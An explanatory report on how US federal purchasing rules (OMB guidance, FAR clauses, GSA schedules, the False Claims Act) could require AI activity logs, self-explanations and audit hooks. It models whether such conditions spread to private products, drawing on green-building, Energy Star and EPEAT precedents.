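# Using government purchasing requirements to mandate AI transparency and monitoring features

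## How governments buy technology and attach conditions

Government procurement is how public bodies buy goods and services from private sellers. A public buyer can set a purchase condition, which is a requirement that a seller must meet to win or keep the contract. Governments have set such conditions for computers, software and office equipment for decades, and some now set them for artificial intelligence. If governments buy only AI systems that they can log, question and test, will companies build those features for everyone?

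A regulation binds every seller within its scope, while a purchase condition binds only companies that choose to sell to the government. A company that dislikes the condition can decline to bid and keep selling the unchanged product to banks and hospitals. US federal policy treats purchasing and regulation separately. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the main instruction to agencies on buying AI, is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. The memorandum covers AI that agencies acquire but not their regulation of AI used by others. Private customers would therefore benefit only indirectly, if a seller decides that making one product for everyone costs less than making two.

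### An AI assistant for a benefits office

Suppose a federal benefits office wants an AI assistant to sort applications into those ready for decision, those missing documents, and those that need a caseworker's closer look. The office wants accurate sorting, and it also asks for three features that would let it check the assistant's work.

An activity log is a time-stamped record of what the system received, did and produced, and who used it. For one application, the log might show that the assistant opened four uploaded files at 9:14, queried a wage database, found no match and moved the application to the missing-documents pile, all under a named caseworker's login. A self-explanation is the AI system's account of the steps or reasons behind its output, such as "no proof of address". Its value depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the output,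 and fluency is not evidence of faithfulness. An audit hook is a built-in interface that lets the buyer or an outside examiner test or inspect the system. The office could use one to submit several hundred invented applications, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's surname, and count how often the system sorts the two into different piles.

Federal policy only partly matches this list. OMB defines explainability as an agency's ability to provide evidence or reasons for a system's output, and says clear documentation is a significant way to achieve it. A seller could arguably meet that definition by supplying a good manual, even if the assistant itself never explains anything. The memorandum has no list of what a log must contain, but it is much more specific about testing, as the contract terms below show.

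Some of the stricter duties apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the primary basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, a person's access to critical government services. An assistant that sorts case files would qualify if its sorting determines who gets paid. It might not qualify if it only sets the order in which caseworkers read the files, though the distinction is less clear if the files placed last wait three months.

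### From need to renewal

Under OMB's memorandum, an office that needs a technology convenes a team, which may include buyers, engineers, lawyers and privacy staff. The office lists the risks and makes an initial judgement about whether the use is high-impact. It then looks at what products are available, using demonstrations in conditions close to its own where practicable.

The office then issues a solicitation, which describes what it wants and how it will choose among offers. Conditions belong in this document because sellers base their prices on it. If a system is likely to have high-impact uses, the office must state in the solicitation what documentation and transparency it will ask of sellers.

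Sellers submit offers, and the office compares them under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal buying, which the government is rewriting. Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* covers commercial products and services. For most such purchases, the office has to weigh only three factors: how well the product meets the requirement, the price, and the seller's past performance. The office can use a simplified procedure, with quotations and a purchase order, for purchases up to $9 million. The new text is still interim. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, virtually all agencies have adopted the interim versions, but the formal proposal for Part 12 appeared only on 18 September 2026.

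OMB adds that agencies must test systems to the greatest extent practicable before choosing one. The contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For its independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself, which should be inaccessible to the seller and as close as possible to the data the system handles in use. The seller must give the agency the access and time it needs to complete the evaluation. An agency may instead let the seller run the tests, provided it oversees them closely and asks for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. In substance, this gives the benefits office a right to an audit hook, though no interface is prescribed.

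After award, an agency official must authorise the system before it goes into use, and the office decides whether to accept what the seller delivers. Under the standard commercial terms in *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), the government may inspect or test what the seller delivers and may demand repair, replacement or a repeat of the service at no extra cost. If that fails, it may seek a lower price. It pays for what it accepts. After acceptance it can still object to a defect, but only within a reasonable time after someone discovered the defect or should have. This time limit is a problem for logs because a gap may go unnoticed until an applicant appeals and a caseworker looks for the record, perhaps a year later.

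The same terms allow changes to the contract only by written agreement of both parties, so an office that forgot to ask for logs must bargain for them with a seller that already has the contract. Renewal is the next good opportunity, and OMB uses it. Starting 180 days after April 3, 2025, the memorandum applies to contracts from new solicitations and to older contracts when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend them.

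### Where a condition enters, and how hard it binds

The office can write the same wish for an activity log into the purchase in four ways, with very different force.

| Form | What the office writes | A product without logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Only sellers whose product keeps an activity log may compete | The office rejects the offer before comparing it |
| Technical specification | The assistant shall record every database query and keep the record for six years | The offer fails, and if the gap appears after delivery the office can refuse the product |
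| Scoring factor | Fuller logs earn a better technical rating | The product can still win on price or past performance |
| Contract clause | Standard wording under which the contractor keeps logs and hands them over on request | The seller may still win, but breaches the contract if it does not add them |

A scoring factor is the weakest way to attach a condition. Bidders earn points for a promise, but the promise binds the winner only if the purchasing office writes it into the contract.

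A specification is weaker than it looks because other parts of the contract can override it. The standard terms in *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* rank the parts of a contract in case they conflict. The schedule of items bought comes first, addenda such as the seller's software licence fourth, and the specification ninth and last. If the seller must provide full logs under the specification but can withhold system records under the licence, the licence prevails. The buying office could probably protect itself by listing the log as an item in the schedule, or by striking the licence term before it signs.

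Higher authorities set most contract clauses. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, a contracting officer may add to a commercial purchase only the clauses the rules prescribe, unless the agency issues a formal deviation or its own purchasing rules call for others. So the benefits office can describe the product it needs, but a standing duty on every AI seller has to come from the agency's leadership, a government-wide rule or the body that holds the contract.

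### Catalogue contracts, resellers and flow-down

That body is often an agency other than the benefits office, such as the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA runs a catalogue of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, through which federal, state, local and tribal buyers can get millions of commercial products and services at prices and terms it has already negotiated (GSA 2026). The contract-data firm Sweetspot, in *Multiple Award Schedule*, puts sales in fiscal year 2025 at more than $50 billion and the number of contract holders at about 14,600. The rewritten Part 12 directs agencies to existing government-wide contracts, such as these, before they run a purchase of their own. According to the slides *Combined GSA Schedule* (2026), GSA's contract fixes the items, prices and basic terms, and the ordering office may seek a better price and add terms.

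A condition in the catalogue contract therefore applies to thousands of sellers and many kinds of buyer, and a small office gets it without negotiating. If an office adds a condition to its own order, the condition applies only to that order.

The company that signs a government contract may not be the one that made the AI, because public bodies often buy software through resellers. For example, a reseller might sell the benefits office a software company's assistant that runs on a third company's model. The office's only contract is then with the reseller, which can't add a logging function to somebody else's model. Contracts can address this through flow-down, which requires the main contractor to pass a clause on to its own suppliers. GSA's new clause for large language models (AI models trained on large amounts of data to produce text in reply to prompts) requires flow-down to suppliers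 that design, develop, deploy or operate the model, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Most government contract terms do not flow down to subcontractors that supply commercial products. The standard subcontracting clause lists the few that must, and the version reproduced in FindLaw's *48.52.244-6 Subcontracts for Commercial Items* lets the contractor add only a minimal number of others, as needed to meet its own obligations. A reseller with a few million dollars in sales also lacks the bargaining power to dictate terms to a large AI company, so it may have to drop the product or promise something it can't deliver.

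### The preference for ordinary commercial products

US law has long pushed agencies to buy what the private market already sells. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, they must buy commercial products and services whenever these meet their needs. The government gets commercial software under the same licence as the public, to the extent that the licence is lawful and meets the government's needs. Sellers generally do not have to hand over technical information that they do not customarily give the public. Agencies should rely, as far as practicable, on the seller's own quality checks before delivery.

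The benefits office can therefore easily ask for a log of user activity if the seller's business customers already get one. If it asks for records of the model's internal working, or for the seller's unpublished test reports, it goes outside customary practice and the seller can object by citing a rule. OMB, however, demands independent testing. That is compatible with relying on the seller's checks, since those come before delivery and the agency's evaluations continue after it, but a contracting officer in a hurry could easily stop at the seller's checks.

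When agencies buy the ordinary commercial edition of a product, a condition the seller meets also changes the product that private customers use. If a condition departs far from commercial practice, the seller may build a government-only version with the required features, or not sell to the government at all.

### Proof, exemptions and waivers

Someone has to verify that the assistant keeps the log. The cheaper method is self-declaration, in which the seller states that the product meets the requirement. Federal purchasing relies heavily on this method, and the standard commercial terms make the seller's representations and certifications part of the contract. The alternative is third-party certification, in which an independent body confirms that the product meets the requirement. It costs more and takes longer, which favours large sellers, and it needs a standard precise enough to test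 against. Both methods are harder to apply to AI because the seller may replace the model behind the assistant after the statement or the test. OMB encourages agencies, but does not oblige them, to require that a new version meet performance standards before the seller deploys it, or that the seller roll back to the old version if the new one fails.

Conditions also have deliberate exemptions. OMB's memorandum does not cover common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, or AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative while doing other work. Under the rewritten Part 12, very small purchases need no written clauses.

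Agencies can also use a waiver, which is official permission to buy a product that does not meet a requirement. For commercial purchases, an agency may waive or rewrite a clause that conflicts with customary commercial practice if a senior purchasing official approves and the clause does not implement a statute or an executive order. A logging clause based only on agency policy could therefore be waived, especially while few private customers ask for logs and sellers can truthfully say the clause is not customary. Separate waivers exist for the risk practices that agencies must follow with high-impact AI, and the National Law Review reports that agencies must publish each of these with a justification. Publication lets outsiders count the exceptions, which is a modest check on their use.

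### What happens when a seller breaks a condition

The office's first remedy is to refuse the product and withhold payment. Under *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions*, the government may also terminate the contract for its own convenience at any time, paying for the share of work done plus reasonable charges. If the seller has failed to meet a term, the government may terminate for cause and owes nothing for what it has not accepted. The contracting officer must usually warn the seller first and give it a chance to fix the fault, and must afterwards report the termination to a federal database of contractor performance. Unless an express warranty provides otherwise, the seller is not liable for consequential damages from defects in accepted items, so the office would probably bear the cost if missing logs left it unable to defend its decisions in court.

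Termination also hurts the buyer. Applications keep arriving, and the office needs another way to sort them by Monday.

The heaviest threat to a contractor comes from a law outside the contract, the False Claims Act. Congress passed it in 1863 to combat fraud by Civil War suppliers. It penalises anyone who knowingly presents a false or fraudulent claim for payment to the federal government, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A defendant found liable pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf.

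The Supreme Court's decision in *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) governs when the Act applies to broken purchase conditions. A Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health programme for poor and disabled people, for counselling by staff who allegedly lacked the required licences. The justices held unanimously that a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific statements about the service that are misleading because of what it omits, but that the broken requirement must also be material to the government's decision to pay. Calling the requirement a condition of payment is not enough to make it material, and neither is a legal right to refuse payment. Mann (2016), in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud*, reads this as a practical test of whether the falsehood is so serious that the government would in fact withhold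 the money.

Suppose the seller of the sorting assistant certifies that the assistant logs every query, knowing that half go unrecorded, and sends an invoice each month. Whether the seller owes triple damages would still depend on how much the logs matter to the office. If the office learns of the gap and keeps paying in full, the Supreme Court treats that as "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material. A seller with good lawyers will know that an office weakens any later fraud case over incomplete logs if it tolerates them for a year because it can't spare the assistant.

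## How a purchase condition changes products sold to everyone

The company that makes the benefits office's sorting assistant also sells it to insurers, hospitals and banks. If the office requires an activity log, the company can add one to the single product it sells to everyone, build a government-only version, or give up the government's business. Private customers get the log only in the first case. When a government's purchase condition changes what private customers buy or are sold, the change is called a spillover.

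### The arithmetic of the three choices

Let R be the company's total yearly revenue and s the government's share of it. The margin m is the fraction of revenue left after subtracting the costs the company would avoid by not making the sale. Building the log has a one-time cost of F. Running it costs a fraction c of the revenue from each customer who has it. Private customers value the log at a fraction b of what they pay, so the company could charge them that much more. Keeping two versions costs V a year for separate testing, updates and support.

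If the company leaves the government market, it loses a profit of m·s·R. If it stays, it pays F to build the log and c·s·R to run it for government customers, whichever version it chooses. A single product adds a net cost of (c − b)(1 − s)R for private customers, while a second version adds V. One product therefore beats two when

(c − b)(1 − s)R < V.

The company stays only if its government business earns more than the cheaper way of complying costs:

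m·s·R > F + c·s·R + the smaller of (c − b)(1 − s)R and V.

Suppose a company has R = $10 billion, m = 50%, F = $20 million and V = $15 million, and its private customers place no value on the log (b = 0). The table charges all of F to one year.

| Running cost and government share | Profit at stake | Cost of one product | Cost of two versions | The company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1%, s = 2% | $100 million | $30 million | $35.2 million | One product for all |
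| c = 1%, s = 2% | $100 million | $120 million | $37 million | Government-only version |
| c = 0.1%, s = 0.2% | $10 million | $30 million | $35 million | Leaves |

The government's share of a company's revenue strongly affects whether the company keeps selling to the government, but has little effect on whether private customers get the log. At a running cost of 0.1%, the company stays once the government supplies more than 0.6% of its revenue. At a running cost of 1%, the government would have to supply more than 85% of revenue before selling one product to everyone became the cheaper way to comply. If the government supplied only 2% and refused to accept government-only versions, the company would stop selling to it, because a single product would cost $120 million to protect $100 million of profit.

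Private customers' willingness to pay for the log can change the result. If they would pay 0.9% more for a log that costs 1% to run, the net cost falls to 0.1% and the company returns to selling one product. If the extra they would pay exceeds the running cost by more than about 0.2% of revenue, private sales repay the cost of building the log within a year, and the company would add it without the condition. With these numbers, the condition changes the private product only when the log's net effect falls in a narrow range, between a cost of about 0.15% of private revenue and a gain of about 0.2%.

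The number of years over which the company recovers F also matters. Spread over five years, the $20 million becomes $4 million a year, and a log with a running cost of 0.1% is justified if government sales bring in only $14 million of profit a year. A 0.2% government share, worth $10 million, is still $4 million short. The government could close the gap by paying more. Brogaard, Gerasimova and colleagues (2026) examined nearly six million US federal contracts from 2007 to 2024 in *It's not easy being green* and found that green contracts cost on average 18% to 43% more than comparable ones. On $20 million of sales, a 43% premium would add $8.6 million, enough to keep the company in the market, but an 18% premium would add only $3.6 million, which is slightly too little.

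When companies leave, fewer bidders compete for the contract. Brännlund, Lundberg and Marklund warn in *Assessment of Green Public Procurement as a Policy Tool* that this loss of competition could offset the environmental gains from a purchase condition. A condition can also be too weak. If nearly every firm already holds the label the government requires, the requirement gives those firms no reason to invest.

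### When a second version is expensive

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a very similar choice for companies facing the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the European market, and then whether to sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere too. The cost of keeping two versions depends largely on how early in development they have to diverge. A rule about training data might force the company to train and maintain two models, which they call early forking. Late changes are much cheaper. For example, Tesla responded to a 2018 revision of European driver-assistance rules by reducing Autopilot's functions in Europe through a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

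With an activity log, the government version and the ordinary version would probably split only at a late stage. The company could record everything for government accounts and switch recording off for the rest, so V may well be small. Faithful self-explanation might require changes to how a developer trains the model, which would give the developer a strong reason to train one model for everybody.

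Splitting a product into separate editions is also easier under a purchase condition than under regulation. A company subject to EU rules has to work out which of its customers are in the EU, whereas a government customer identifies itself by signing a contract. If the company already keeps a separate edition for public buyers, adding one more difference adds little expense. Siegmann and Anderljung expected record-keeping to be among the requirements most likely to spread beyond the EU. They thought requirements for various government uses of AI were less likely to spread, because those markets tend to be regional. Their forecasts concerned regulation in a market that they put at 15% or more of world AI spending, so they give a government that supplies 2% of a company's revenue only limited reason to expect its own requirements to spread.

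### How the wider market can respond

The model holds costs and tastes fixed, but government demand can change both. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, describe several ways this might happen, as background to their finding that Californian cities' green rules for public buildings increased private certification.

The simplest mechanism is economies of scale. If a feature becomes cheaper as sellers make more of it, government orders reduce its price for everyone. Those orders can also attract new suppliers where entry is expensive relative to the size of the market, and the added competition lowers prices further. In software, the saving would probably fall mostly on the fixed cost of developing the feature, because once someone has written a good logging component, other companies can buy it.

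Agreement on one standard can matter even if costs don't fall. Buyers and suppliers may all hold back from a new standard because an investment in the wrong one would be wasted, a deadlock that economists call excess inertia. A government that names a standard in its contracts gives them one to adopt together. Simcoe and Toffel cite the US organic programme, which the Department of Agriculture developed partly because competing private labels had confused farmers and consumers. A common format for activity logs would let a hospital read several sellers' records with one tool, which makes each log more valuable to the hospital and so raises b. But the government may settle on a poor standard, perhaps one that the industry wrote to head off stricter regulation, which private buyers then find hard to abandon.

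A similar deadlock affects the supply of specialists. Property developers hesitate to commission green buildings when few architects know the standard, and architects hesitate to train until they see demand. Simcoe and Toffel also cite earlier research finding that government purchases of vehicles that run on either petrol or ethanol led more local filling stations to sell ethanol. A laboratory that might certify AI systems won't hire examiners for a test that nobody orders. Government orders could pay for the first examiners, and banks could then hire them too.

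Labels can increase private demand directly. Customers often cannot judge a product's safety even after using it, and Siegmann and Anderljung think this is likely for some AI systems, especially if quality includes freedom from discrimination. Sellers then compete on what customers can see, such as price. A hospital with no testing staff might look for the government's mark, or copy the requirement into its own contracts. It might also conclude that the government is already doing enough, a possibility Simcoe and Toffel raise. They also raise the possibility that a sharp pass mark leads suppliers to cluster just above it, including some that would otherwise have exceeded it by more.

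### Public demand and new technology

A government may also want a feature that no seller yet knows how to build. Besides funding the research through grants, it can encourage sellers to develop the feature by offering to buy the finished product. In 2004 the French, German and British governments called for public procurement across Europe to spur innovation. Edler and Georghiou (2007), in *Public procurement and innovation*, treat procurement, regulation and standardisation as the main ways a government can promote innovation from the demand side.

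How much a purchase encourages improvement depends on what it rewards. Purchasing guidelines often set a minimum, such as a percentage of recycled content, but *Greener Public Purchasing as an Environmental Policy Instrument* (Marron, 2004) notes that they may also favour suppliers who exceed official standards. *The greener, the better?* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida, 2024) studied a US federal programme that tells agencies to buy products containing as much recovered material as practicable. It compared 356 listed companies that won green contracts with 667 that did not, before and after each winner's first green award. Winners then spent more on research and development, and their emissions per dollar of assets fell by about 5% relative to the other companies. The reduction became statistically detectable in the second year after the award.

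Because the researchers measured emissions for the whole company, the result suggests that green contracts changed production well beyond the goods delivered to agencies. However, they found no detectable fall in total emissions and did not measure whether private customers bought greener products. The programme's design supports scoring AI explanations on how often they pass a faithfulness test, because under a pass-or-fail rule a company that has passed gains nothing from improving further. Scoring is still a weak way to exclude bad products.

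### When public demand drives private buyers away

Government demand can also reduce private purchases of the compliant product. According to Marron (1997) in *Buying Green*, the effect depends on how the product's cost changes with volume. If each extra unit costs more to make than the last, government orders push up the price and some private buyers go back to the ordinary product.

Suppose that in a simple market, private buyers take d fewer units and suppliers make e more for every dollar added to the price. A government order for G additional units then raises the price by G/(d + e), and private purchases fall by dG/(d + e). If d and e are equal, an order for 1,000 units displaces 500 private purchases. If suppliers cannot expand at all, the order displaces all 1,000, and total use of the compliant product does not change. With large economies of scale, government orders can instead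 lower the cost, and private buyers may purchase more.

Herweg, Köszegi and Schmidt (2026) find a related result in *Some Simple Economics of Green Markets*. When demand for green goods is too weak relative to supply, increasing it further moves other buyers towards ordinary goods and raises total harm.

Most software features should avoid this problem. Digital products are expensive to develop but cheap to distribute, so supplying logs to the benefits office doesn't reduce the supply for hospitals. Displacement is more plausible where compliance takes people's time. If a condition required examination by an accredited laboratory and there were only a few, government orders would lengthen the queue and raise fees for private customers. The same orders might help those customers later, once more examiners had qualified.

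Chiappinelli and colleagues looked for displacement among federal contractors and found that revenue from other customers rose after a company's first green contract. This is only weak evidence against Marron's argument. The winners already differed significantly from the other companies on this measure before they won, so the researchers draw no causal conclusion. The measure also covers all private sales, so a company could have sold private customers more of its ordinary products while its recycled ones went to federal agencies.

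### What a study must compare to show a spillover

Suppose a government starts to require activity logs, and over the next two years the share of its contractors' products for private customers that keep logs rises from 30% to 60%. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, perhaps because private customers read about expensive failures. A study therefore needs to compare these products with similar ones from companies that the condition did not affect. If logging among those rose from 30% to 50% over the same period, the estimated effect of the condition is the remaining 10 percentage points.

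This estimate is credible only if the two groups were following the same trend beforehand. Companies choose whether to bid, and those already planning to add logs have the most reason to bid. Simcoe and Toffel faced the same problem, because the cities that adopted green-building rules were larger, wealthier and greener than the rest. They compared these cities with others that had a similar population and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, then checked whether certification had followed the same trend in both groups before the rules.

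The study must also measure what private customers get. Simcoe and Toffel counted privately owned buildings and excluded from their main comparison seven cities whose rules also bound private developers. For AI, a researcher would have to examine the version sold to hospitals and banks, including its price and default settings. If private customers must pay extra for a log, or if it stays off unless they ask, there is little spillover.

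Other rules can produce the same change at the same time. The Californian data stop in 2008, partly because a statewide green-building policy took effect the following year. A study of AI logs would have to separate the effect of the purchase condition from that of the record-keeping requirements in the EU's AI Act.

Spillover can also make a study understate the effect, because companies with no government customers may add logs like their rivals' and so stop being an unaffected comparison group. Simcoe and Toffel examined this possibility by comparing cities next to an adopting city with matched cities elsewhere. AI companies often sell the same product nationally or worldwide, which leaves few unaffected places to compare. A researcher could instead compare the features the government demanded with similar features of the same product that it did not demand. If the three-choice model is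 right, the demanded features that cost little to run should appear in private editions, while the expensive ones stay in government-only versions.

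## Environmental standards for computers, electronics and buildings

Governments have attached environmental conditions to their purchases for decades, so researchers have been able to measure what private buyers did afterwards. The most careful study covers buildings in California. The closest parallel to a logging requirement is a 1993 order that required US agencies to buy computers with an automatic sleep mode, which the owner could switch off, as with logging.

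### Green building rules in California

Simcoe and Toffel studied LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a certificate from the nonprofit US Green Building Council. A developer registers a project, collects points for measures ranging from bicycle racks to cleaning up contaminated land, and applies for the certificate after construction. The fees are small, but extra design work and paperwork cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project. Some cities began to require the certificate for their own buildings. Irvine, for example, adopted this requirement in 2005 for new public construction of more than 5,000 square feet.

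The researchers matched cities on population and Prius ownership by sorting them into bands, keeping only the bands that contained both adopting and non-adopting cities, and weighting the non-adopting cities so that both groups had the same mix of bands. This left 26 adopting cities and 180 others. The two groups no longer differed significantly in income, education or number of solar installations, even though the matching did not use these factors. California's four largest cities dropped out because they had no suitable counterparts. The comparison of neighbouring cities covered 80 cities that had no rule of their own.

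| Cities compared, 2001–2008 | Extra private LEED registrations per year | Extra accredited professionals per year |
|---|---|---|
| 26 with a rule, against 180 matched cities | 2.1 (30%) | 9.2 (22%) |
| 80 neighbours, against 291 matched cities | 0.15 (12%) | 0.7 (10%) |

The percentages compare one year's gain with the average total a city had built up by 2008. Accredited professionals are architects, contractors and others who have passed an examination on the standard. All the differences are statistically significant at the usual level except the difference of 9.2 professionals, which is significant only at a looser level.

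The neighbouring cities matter more than their small numbers suggest because they help separate the effect of the purchase condition from that of a council's other support for green building. A council that wants green public buildings may also speed up permits for green private projects, and the effect of those permits would then be wrongly attributed to the purchase condition. A neighbour that adopted nothing has no such reason to favour green developers, but its architects work across the city line. The median distance between a building site and the office of its architect or main contractor was 28 miles.

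Simcoe and Toffel also tested why the effect occurred. The rules did not work best in cities with greener tastes, as they should have if they had mainly made people aware of LEED, or in small markets, as they should have if they had mainly lowered suppliers' prices. To isolate the role of specialists, they used rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away, which could bring more accredited professionals into an area without directly affecting its developers. More professionals led to more private registrations. In a separate test, each private registration led to about three more professionals. Both results fit the deadlock described earlier, in which developers and architects wait for each other.

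It remains uncertain whether the rules caused these effects. When the researchers followed the same cities before and after adoption, the estimated effect in the adopting cities was still positive but no longer statistically significant. It remained significant in neighbouring cities, but professionals there had been gaining accreditation faster than in the matched cities even before the rules took effect. The researchers suggest that public debate ahead of a vote might explain this earlier growth. Regional enthusiasm for green building could also explain it, and could have led to both the rules and the accreditations. Matching can't rule this out because it only accounts for differences that were measured.

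The study also counted registrations, which declare an intention to certify, and did not measure energy use. Conditions favoured spillover. Government accounts for about 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, and certified buildings rent for 3% to 5% more. In the earlier three-choice model, this means that the government's share was large and private customers would pay for the feature. Simcoe and Toffel advise caution about markets without these advantages.

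### The 1993 order on Energy Star computers

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created Energy Star in 1992 as a voluntary label for computers and monitors that enter a low-power "sleep" mode when idle. The first limit was 30 watts for each device, about 70% below normal use. Manufacturers had seen little reason to add such modes. According to Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012) on computers and monitors, one large manufacturer had considered them for its main product line until its marketing department advised against it.

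*Executive Order 12845*, which President Clinton signed on 21 April 1993, gave federal agencies 180 days to ensure that all personal computers, monitors and printers they acquired met the Energy Star requirements. The sleep feature had to be active when the equipment shipped, and agencies had to explain its benefits in routine computer training. An agency head could exempt a purchase on grounds of availability, cost, performance or the agency's mission, but had to report the exemptions to GSA each year.

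The order describes the federal government as the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment but doesn't give its share of sales. The EPA put federal spending on computer hardware and software at more than $4.1 billion in the year before it launched the label. *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* (Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues) puts the whole public sector, including states, schools and hospitals, at 10% to 20% of most economies.

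Harris and colleagues credit the order with changing manufacturers' behaviour. They say manufacturers paid little attention to the label until April 1993, then rushed to modify and test their products to avoid losing federal sales or falling behind with private buyers, whom they expected to follow the government's lead. Two of the authors worked for the federal programme that promotes efficient purchasing, so they were not neutral. Even so, by the end of 1994 ENERGY STAR had more than 2,000 qualified models, including printers, and every major manufacturer took part.

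The timing suggests that much of the move to efficient computers was under way before Clinton signed the order. *Asleep on the job*, an article about the label's launch, lists Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard among 18 companies that had agreed to improve their desktop equipment, with labelled products due from June 1993. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Computer industry adopts green policies* retells a press report of 3 May 1993, twelve days after the signing, which put the number of manufacturers introducing efficient computers at about 70. Twelve days is too short to design a computer, although the order may well have persuaded some companies to announce what they already had.

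The standard was also easy to meet. In *Energy Star PCs Debut*, a trade newsletter article, Feibus (1993) found that the first labelled machines differed little from their predecessors apart from small changes to built-in software, fewer expansion slots and the logo. Some computers already used less than 30 watts while fully active. He thought the EPA had set an easy limit because a strict one might have driven manufacturers away in the middle of a price war. He expected real improvement within months, as chip makers adapted power-saving notebook designs for desktops, and thought the first models had a fair chance of selling well, if only because the government would buy them.

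The order probably brought in the slower companies and sped up a change that the others had already begun, but without a comparison group nobody can say by how much. Because sleep mode cost almost nothing to add, manufacturers had no reason to build a separate version for the government. The order required whatever Energy Star required, so each time the EPA tightened the label, federal buyers could demand more without a new order. The lenient first limit mattered less over time, and the limit for sleep mode eventually fell from 30 watts to 2 or less.

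### Sleep modes that never ran

A computer's sleep feature saves energy only if the computer actually goes to sleep. In the 1990s, researchers began walking through offices at night to see how many did. In *Measured energy savings and performance of power-managed personal computers and monitors*, Nordman, Piette and Kinney (1996) audited several dozen Energy Star machines and found the feature fully enabled on only 11% of the computers, though it worked on about two thirds of the monitors.

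Nordman, Meier and Piette compiled 17 other surveys in *PC and Monitor Night Status*, and the results were very uneven. One from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1995 covered more than 1,150 computers, over 350 of them Energy Star models, and implied that power management was working on none. The reviewers' best estimate was that, at the end of the decade, it worked on 35% of Energy Star computers and 65% of Energy Star monitors. They warned that the data lacked statistical rigour, but both figures were well below the 100% assumed in an earlier forecast of the savings.

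The causes were mostly outside the manufacturers' control. Microsoft's Windows NT 4.0, an operating system common in offices, did not support power management as shipped. Office networks could keep a machine awake, a problem Feibus had foreseen in 1993. Users and administrators turned power management off, and software updates reset it.

Desktops were no better by 2003. Roberson, Webber and colleagues (2004), in *After-hours Power Status of Office Equipment*, surveyed offices, schools and clinics in three states after working hours, using a current meter to tell sleeping computers from those that were on. Of 1,453 desktops, 36% were off. Only 6% of the rest were asleep, compared with more than 70% of the monitors that people had left on. The researchers do not present the sample as representative. The monitors' sleep feature worked much better when it did not depend on the computer's settings.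 Of the monitors left on, 98% went to sleep by themselves when the attached desktop was off, but only 53% went to sleep when the desktop was on and had to send a signal first.

ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* on power management later estimated that the feature was enabled on about 95% of office monitors and 25% of office desktops. But users surveyed by CalPlug (2014) reported that 84% of office desktops went to sleep or shut down automatically. The two figures for desktops come from different samples, so the gap may not be entirely error, but it is a good reason to inspect machines rather than rely on users' reports.

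Clinton's order required sleep features to be active on delivery, but it could not keep them active after a technician reinstalled the operating system. Executive Order 13423 later made the agencies themselves responsible for activating the features, according to *Product Purchasing and Computer Power Management for Federal Agencies*. The equivalent for an AI system would be a contract that requires working logs throughout its term and an agency that checks them.

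Definitions can also let products qualify because of features that buyers may not use. In 2001 President Bush ordered agencies to buy products that draw no more than one watt on standby, where such products were available and cost-effective. Officials first proposed to define standby as the state in which a device is off or not performing its main purpose. After discussions with industry, they instead defined standby power as the lowest power a device draws while plugged in. The new definition was easy to test, but Harris and colleagues concede that an appliance with a hard off-switch can meet the limit even if its owner never uses the switch.

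That order did produce information that anyone could use. Officials found too little data to set limits, so they opened a public database and invited manufacturers to submit measurements. It grew from 80 products by 6 manufacturers at the start of 2002 to nearly 1,500 products by 27 manufacturers a year later. Harris and colleagues forecast that after five years the policy would save federal agencies about 230 gigawatt-hours a year and all US consumers nearly 4,000. The larger figure relies on spillover beyond the government, which people involved in the programme had projected but nobody had yet observed.

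### EPEAT and Apple's brief exit

The Electronic Product Environmental Assessment Tool (EPEAT), introduced in 2006, is a public register that rates computers bronze, silver or gold on energy use as well as toxic components, packaging, lifespan and ease of recycling. AFP's *San Francisco sours on Apple computers* (2012) explains that manufacturers and other interested parties set the criteria, and that manufacturers' fees fund the register. Companies declare that their own products qualify, and the register checks a sample of the declarations afterwards, so a false claim can stand until it is tested.

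An Energy Department official told GCN (2008) that the department had written EPEAT into its purchasing rules 8 to 12 months before the register opened. CSRwire (2007) reported that President Bush had made it general policy in 2007 that at least 95% of the computers federal agencies bought should be on the register, provided the products met their needs. FEMP's *Covered Product Category*, guidance from the Energy Department's programme for federal energy management, reminded agencies that computers often come through IT service companies, so contracts with those companies needed to include the efficiency requirements.

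The tiers gave manufacturers a reason to compete only if buyers asked for the higher ones. The Army set its minimum at bronze, so a manufacturer gained nothing under that rule by reaching gold, though the rating could still help with other customers.

In late June 2012, Apple told EPEAT to take 39 of its desktops, notebooks and monitors off the register and said it would submit no more products, according to AP (2012). Apple gave no clear reason, but the press suspected the reason was its newest MacBook Pro. The laptop's battery was glued to the frame, and EPEAT required batteries to be removable with ordinary tools.

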